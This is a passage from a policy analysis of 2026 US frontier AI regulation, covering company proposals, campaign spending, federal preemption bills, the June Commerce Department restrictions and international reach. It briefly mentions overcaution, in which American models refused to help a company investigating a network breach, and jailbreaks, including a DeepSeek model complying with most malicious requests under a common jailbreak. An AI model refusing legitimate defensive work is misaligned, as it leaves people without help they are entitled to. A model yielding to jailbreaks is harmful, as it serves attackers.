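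Google has practical reasons for this design. An industry-funded body could pay enough to hire experts, confidentiality would protect information that attackers could use, and a government agency would have the final say. But outsiders couldn't read the audits, so they couldn't check whether the body treated Google and a challenger alike.

OpenAI would give the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models. This would formally keep the standard under public control, but OpenAI also wants the center to work with developers on ways to measure AI that improves itself, partly using the developers' own data. Khan thinks influence over these benchmarks would last longer than influence over the statute, because the tests determine what a neutral law requires in practice. Khan also questions the need for a private assessment industry, since there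 are only about five leading developers and the government could assess them itself.

Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer and would be mostly free to publish their concerns. The developer would have less control than under Google's plan.

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a body much like Google's, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release, and the tests could later become compulsory. According to Kahn, Sacks thought the idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. That preference makes sense if he mainly objects to government licensing, but it would be strange if he were mainly worried about capture.

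FINRA's record suggests that an industry-funded regulator may be too lenient. Kahn cites a former FINRA enforcement chief who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label brokerages as high-risk, it labeled none, although a consulting firm thought at least 13 deserved the label.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding with how credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis, when they took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but use only outside money to write the standards. This division is sensible because a challenger can use the shared tools too, while the definition of "safe" may determine whether it can sell its product at all.

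### When a federal law replaces stricter ones

OpenAI's blueprint matches capture theory most closely on preemption. It would stop states from regulating the same frontier risks, and the federal evaluator it proposes could not block a release. No state law in force has a stronger barrier to release, so little would be lost immediately, but states could no longer add one. Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before the federal tests are ready, neither system will be working in the meantime. To OpenAI's credit, it opposes blanket protection from liability.

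Anthropic would preserve state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong, and would have courts resolve unclear cases in the states' favor, but it would measure strength against its own framework. Google hopes that foreign governments will automatically accept models verified by the body it proposes. If those governments agreed, the models could bypass stricter checks abroad.

### Campaign money on both sides

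AI companies and investors have also put money into elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total for 2026 at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

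The networks announced their own fundraising totals, which Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The spending figures for June come from Fortune (2026) and include allied groups.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Major known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic (at least $20 million) |
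| Announced fundraising | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Election spending by late June, with allies | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, though such gifts can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

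The industry is divided over strict regulation. Leading the Future's goals fit the prediction that companies will try to replace stricter laws, while Public First resembles Yandle's coalition, since a company and safety advocates support the same rules. Anthropic, which supports regulation, has money at stake, but so does Andreessen Horowitz, which opposes it and invests in AI start-ups.

The spending seems to have achieved little. Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost his congressional primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's affiliates then spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But election results don't measure all of the industry's influence. Citation Needed notes that Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated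 with Leading the Future, campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to disclose its donors.

### Does the motive matter?

A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, came out in favor of international limits in 1986, when it expected to sell the substitutes. The limits worked, and the ozone layer is recovering.

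A rule with a good purpose can also contain an unfair provision. After Mattel recalled millions of toys in 2007, many because of lead paint, Congress required independent laboratories to test children's products. The law let companies use their own laboratories with regulators' approval, which Mattel obtained. Small toymakers had to pay outside laboratories until 2011, when Congress eased the testing requirements for them without having to settle whether Mattel sincerely cared about lead.

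Motive is more useful as evidence when outsiders can't check a company's claims, such as what a stricter rule would cost or whether a test is ready. Suppose half of all proposed rules would benefit the public, and a developer supports 80 percent of those. If it also supports 60 percent of the bad ones because many would make it money, its support raises the chance that a rule is good only from 50 to 57 percent. If it supports just 20 percent of the bad ones, the chance rises to 80 percent. A developer's support is therefore the strongest evidence for a rule when the rule would cost it money, and an investor's opposition is the strongest evidence against a rule when the investor would profit from it.

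A developer might ask for rules that bind its rivals either to keep them out of the market or to escape a dangerous race. One way to distinguish these motives is to see how it reacts to changes that help challengers, such as free first evaluations, published audits and a standards board without industry seats. None of these would weaken the safety requirements, so a developer that only wanted to escape the race would have little reason to oppose them.

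## Can one standard apply across states and countries?

Congress could set one safety standard for every frontier developer in the United States, but by early December 2026 it had not done so. One major obstacle is disagreement about how much state law a federal standard should replace. A government can also apply its rules to foreign companies that sell in its market, but it has much less power over a developer abroad that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download.

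### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling stops them from going further. Suppose Congress gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois could demand a report within 24 hours under a floor, but not under a ceiling. A ceiling works by preempting state law, and it can cover only incident reports, for example, or every state rule on AI development.

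According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House wants federal law to broadly preempt state regulation of AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, also calls for a single preemptive statute and describes a patchwork of rules as costly, confusing and self-defeating. Preemption can also be defended on democratic grounds, because the leading American developers all do business in California, and its legislature can therefore affect the models used by Texans, who have no vote in its elections.

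Safety groups mostly want states to stay free to act. ARI president Brad Carson objects in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a House draft would turn the current floor into a ceiling. He argues that states have protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. However, ARI would accept a narrow ceiling on specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk, if the federal law met its minimum conditions.

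In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). The ban would have put almost no federal standard in place of state rules. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a reliable federal ceiling on state rules needs an act of Congress.

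California's SB 53 contains a useful compromise. The state can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of its own. A developer would then file one report, and California would still have its law if the federal rule ended.

### How costly is a patchwork?

The state frontier laws already impose mostly the same duties, and CSIS found that state bills differ more in which developers they cover. For example, a pending Michigan bill would apply to models that cost more than $5 million in compute, if the developer had spent over $100 million on such models in the previous 12 months.

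A rough calculation shows how much this agreement matters. Suppose complying with the first state law takes a developer 2,000 hours a year, at $200 an hour, and the developer can reuse 90 percent of that work in every other state. Complying in three states would take 2,400 hours a year, and complying in all fifty would take 11,800 hours and cost about $2.4 million. If the developer could reuse only half the work, complying in all fifty would cost $10.2 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, those two costs are about 0.5 and 2 percent of revenue. Only three states have such laws, so the patchwork is not yet a serious expense for frontier developers.

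Differences between states would be a much bigger problem if states could block releases. Suppose ten states each had to approve a model, and each wrongly rejected 5 percent of safe models. If their mistakes were independent, at least one state would reject a safe model about 40 percent of the time. A single national decision is therefore much more valuable for strict rules than for disclosure rules. No state currently requires developers to get its approval before a release.

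A better argument for federal law is that states lack the staff and powers to supervise developers well. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. In Illinois, developers will pay their own auditors, and the statute gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete by giving developers as little trouble as possible. A federal agency could license the auditors and set minimum requirements for their work.

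### The federal proposals of 2026

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its transparency rules copy parts of SB 53 almost word for word, but it adds federal rulemaking and outside auditors who would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. On July 23, Obernolte introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes another cosponsor, Scott Franklin, who calls the bill a "targeted approach" that covers only a handful of companies.

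John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the Senate's own negotiations, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took no part and published a separate framework in October.

| | Main duties | Who enforces | Effect on state law | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, outside audits | A federal AI center and state attorneys general | Bars laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years | Discussion draft |
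| FRONTIER Act, July | Frameworks that meet federal minimums, incident reports within 72 hours, outside audits | Commerce Department, US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | Bars new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Bill in the House |
| Senate draft, September | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Government could block a release, subject to court challenge | Overrides state AI laws | No published text by mid-September |
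| Cantwell's framework, October | Federal standards, continuous testing, and an audit before release | Undecided | Not specified | Principles only |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed bill. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one below:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents.
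- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework, an annual audit and an entry in a public register.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body.

The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the spending test because it would catch laboratories that spend enormous sums and earn little. It predicts that the test will reveal more about Safe Superintelligence, a secretive company once valued at $32 billion. But a laboratory leaves the lowest tier only if it meets both the spending test and the revenue test, so one with almost no sales would stay there however much it spent. California's revenue test would also miss such a laboratory.

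The outside body would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is a loose performance standard, because a developer can claim very large benefits for a powerful model. If the body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time on a full one. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

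It is less clear what would happen to a model that failed the assessment without posing an imminent danger. Bullock raised the same problem with the June draft, which had penalties for refusing an auditor access to records but no clear ones for ignoring the auditor's advice. The Senate draft would address this more directly by letting the government block a model it judged unsafe. But the negotiators still disagreed about who would run the tests. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges".

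Cantwell's framework would be stricter still. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that no covered model be released until an independent audit confirms it meets federal standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards, including special ones for open-source models. A committee aide said penalties might be civil or criminal, but left the details for later talks.

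### How much state law would Congress cancel?

Bullock thinks courts would read the phrase "specifically regulating the development" in the June draft broadly, even though it sounds narrow. Courts tend to look at what a state law does in practice, since states could otherwise avoid preemption through clever wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law reserved for the federal government.

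By the same reasoning, the draft might cancel a state's child safety rule for chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly cancel a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. He considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. His biggest worry is that it would also prevent stronger state laws from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be greater.

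The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this objection. It would override state rules only on frontier transparency, outside audits and incident reports, and would leave in place general laws, rules on how people use AI and protections for minors. This is close to fair, because states would lose powers mainly where the federal government had taken on the same work.

A state law that forbade unsafe releases, as SB 1047 would have, doesn't clearly fall into any of the categories the bill would displace. A court might let such a law stand or find that it interfered with the federal system for emergency orders. Developers would want Congress to settle this in the bill's text, since a state power to block models would affect them far more than another reporting deadline.

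### What the midterm elections change

None of these proposals had become law by early December. On September 29, the day of the White House accord, opponents blocked a separate bill to mandate reviews. Two more House plans emerged in November, but they did not change the law.

The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but under different leadership. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers, and expects the patchwork of state laws to survive. The new Congress could still bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe.

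Cantwell may become chair of the Commerce Committee, which would give her framework a much better chance of becoming a bill. A broad federal ceiling on state rules with few federal duties now looks unlikely. But President Trump can veto a strict law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A plausible compromise would combine stronger federal duties with narrow preemption, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do. New York's law and most of Illinois's will take effect in January, so developers will have three state laws to follow before the new Congress can pass a law.

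### The restrictions of June 2026

On June 12, without waiting for a statute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours.

In an August letter, five senators described what followed (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The department first cited a security concern without saying what it was. The concern was later said to be a narrow jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. After private negotiations, some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

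President Trump had signed an order earlier that month setting up voluntary reviews of new models, but companies had no warning from it that the government might use export controls to withdraw a released model. Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime, and thinks that even if the decision was justified, the government should not have had to improvise it from powers meant for other purposes.

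The interventions may have been reasonable responses to real dangers, but it is hard to judge whether they were fair because the government published no criteria. Suppose two competing models have the same jailbreak, and officials hear about only one. The company that makes that model loses eighteen days of sales, and its rival gains some of its customers. A written rule that required the same test for both models would make both companies fix the problem. They could also run the test themselves before release, instead of finding out afterwards what officials would accept.

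Unpublished criteria also make good relations with officials more valuable. David Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of regulatory capture eight months before the order. Without published criteria or a public explanation, outsiders can't tell whether that dispute influenced the decision. A competitor in the same position could reasonably spend money on lobbying as well as on better safeguards.

A written rule can still be unfair if its thresholds favor established companies, and it may be too slow for an unexpected danger. Officials can publish their criteria for intervening while keeping the evidence confidential, and they have good reasons to keep the details of a jailbreak secret while a company fixes it. The senators asked how the administration would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable capability, and how it would treat developers with comparable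 models consistently.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could get a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill might not prevent a repeat of June, because the Commerce Department could use export controls again by citing a different kind of security concern.

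### Would an American standard help Chinese developers?

The senators also argue that unpredictable restrictions push customers toward Chinese models. They note that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. They add that after OpenAI's models broke into a company's network, the company used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help.

Neither example is strong evidence about a written safety standard. A share price can rise for many reasons, and it doesn't measure how many customers a company has. The refusals came from overly broad safeguards that blocked a legitimate investigator, which is a good reason to give verified defenders better access. The senators themselves conclude that clear federal standards would help American companies.

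A standard could still reduce the leaders' advantage, depending on what it delays. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If every American model waits two months for a test while research continues, the lead that customers see shrinks to four months and stays there. If a rule instead slows research by 10 percent, the leaders lose 1.2 months every year and their lead disappears in five years. If it halves the speed of research, the lead disappears in one year. A country can therefore adopt a testing requirement alone much more easily than a serious limit on the pace of development.

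This calculation assumes that Chinese progress is independent of American progress, which probably exaggerates the loss. Chinese developers can learn from published American research and train on the outputs of American models, so they have less to copy if American developers slow down. But a Chinese developer with enough chips and good ideas of its own could use the delay to get ahead, so this effect can't justify an unlimited slowdown.

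On paper, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a Chinese company that sold access to its models in America the same duties as an American company of the same size. The act covers AI in both interstate and foreign commerce, and the summary defines a frontier developer as any entity operating in such commerce that has trained a large enough model.

The compute threshold is a bigger gap. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind DeepSeek's success in early 2025, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb:

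6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ parameters × 1.48 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's model used about a third of the compute needed to reach the European threshold and a thirtieth of that needed to reach the American one. The American laws would not have covered it even if DeepSeek had been based in San Francisco. Newer Chinese models may use more compute, but a developer that gets similar results with much less has an advantage under these rules.

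Open weights make the gap more serious because users can remove a model's safeguards, which may already be weak. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. An American standard would reduce the danger from the most capable models, but attackers could still use a foreign model that is some months behind.

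### China's own rules

China also regulates its AI developers. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. This process held up a Baidu product for six months in 2023, longer than any American safety law has delayed one.

However, these rules mostly address different dangers. They focus heavily on political content and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Research that a company doesn't offer to the public is exempt. A Chinese developer could therefore comply without showing that foreigners can't use its downloadable model to make a pathogen.

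Chinese authorities also show signs of interest in catastrophic risk. Their national safety framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The framework is guidance rather than binding law, but it weakens the claim that Chinese officials would never consider a common standard. The two governments already name several of the same dangers, so they could begin by comparing tests for them.

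### How far European law reaches

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Offering a model as a free download can count as putting it on the market. Most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU, but those that publish open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

This gives the EU power over Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which want European customers. A developer can comply worldwide, make a separate version for Europe or stay out. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the last option. If a developer clearly excludes Europe but another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company takes on the model developer's duties. This protects the European market but could put a heavy burden on a small firm that didn't train the model and knows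 little about how it works.

Enforcement is harder against a company with no European business. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company claimed European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download its open-weight models. A regulator can threaten the companies that host or sell such models, which may reduce the models' commercial use, but it can't recall copies people already have.

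European law has also influenced American rules less than its reach might suggest. CSIS thinks the two sets of rules developed together, because many of the same companies and experts took part in both. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led the work on risk mitigation for the EU's code, while Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and the California report. American policy also influenced Europe's, since the compute threshold in President Biden's executive order became a reference point for the European negotiators.

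### Accepting each other's tests

Even similar laws can make a developer repeat the same work. Suppose American, European and British evaluators each need six weeks to test a model. If they work one after another, the tests take 18 weeks. Under mutual recognition, in which governments accept each other's test results, one six-week test could serve all three.

Drug regulation shows that applying one standard across countries is possible but slow. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to work toward accepting each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the US did not recognize the inspectors of every EU country until 2019. Recognition also depends on continued trust. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, European regulators reviewed the aircraft themselves and cleared it about two months later than the Americans did.

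Government AI evaluators have started working together across borders. American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, and that November ten members, including the EU but not China, launched an international network of such institutes. Both Cantwell and the sponsors of the House bills want the United States to lead on international standards. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan say they want to work with "like-minded partners", which would probably also exclude China.

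As with private auditors, developers might pick the most lenient evaluator, and governments might compete to attract developers. An agreement would need minimum requirements for evaluators, and each government would need the right to repeat a test it finds suspicious. Full recognition of each other's tests is also difficult because the EU covers risks that American laws leave out, such as threats to fundamental rights. An American test for biological weapons could satisfy only part of the European requirements.

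Governments could share test results more easily than they could accept each other's decisions. Evaluators could agree on how to measure the help a model gives a novice, and each government could still decide how much help was too much. That would avoid most of the repeated work without requiring the US and the EU to agree on acceptable risk. Some cyber and weapons tests would remain secret, so close allies would probably be the first to recognize each other's results.

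### Which developers remain out of reach?

| Developer | US rules | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| American company that sells in Europe | Apply | Apply |
| American company that uses a model only for its own research | Apply in part | Generally don't apply |
| Chinese company that sells access in America and Europe | Apply above the thresholds | Apply, and the EU can restrict sales |
| Chinese company that only publishes weights | Very hard to enforce | Very hard to enforce |
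| Chinese company that serves only China | Don't apply | Don't apply |

Secret military projects are also out of reach. So are most developers, in any country, whose models fall below the compute thresholds, although the EU can designate a smaller model that enters its market. The second row matters because the most powerful models may stay inside a company for months before outsiders can buy access. Only the government of the country where the developer works is well placed to supervise it during that period, so European rules can't substitute for American ones.

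The United States has other tools for influencing the Chinese developers in the last two rows. Export controls on chips can limit their computing power, whether or not they sell anything in America. Governments can also pressure the platforms that host dangerous models. But neither tool makes a developer test its models or follow a safety framework. A standard that required Chinese developers to do these things would need the Chinese government's cooperation, and each side would need a way to check that the other was enforcing it.
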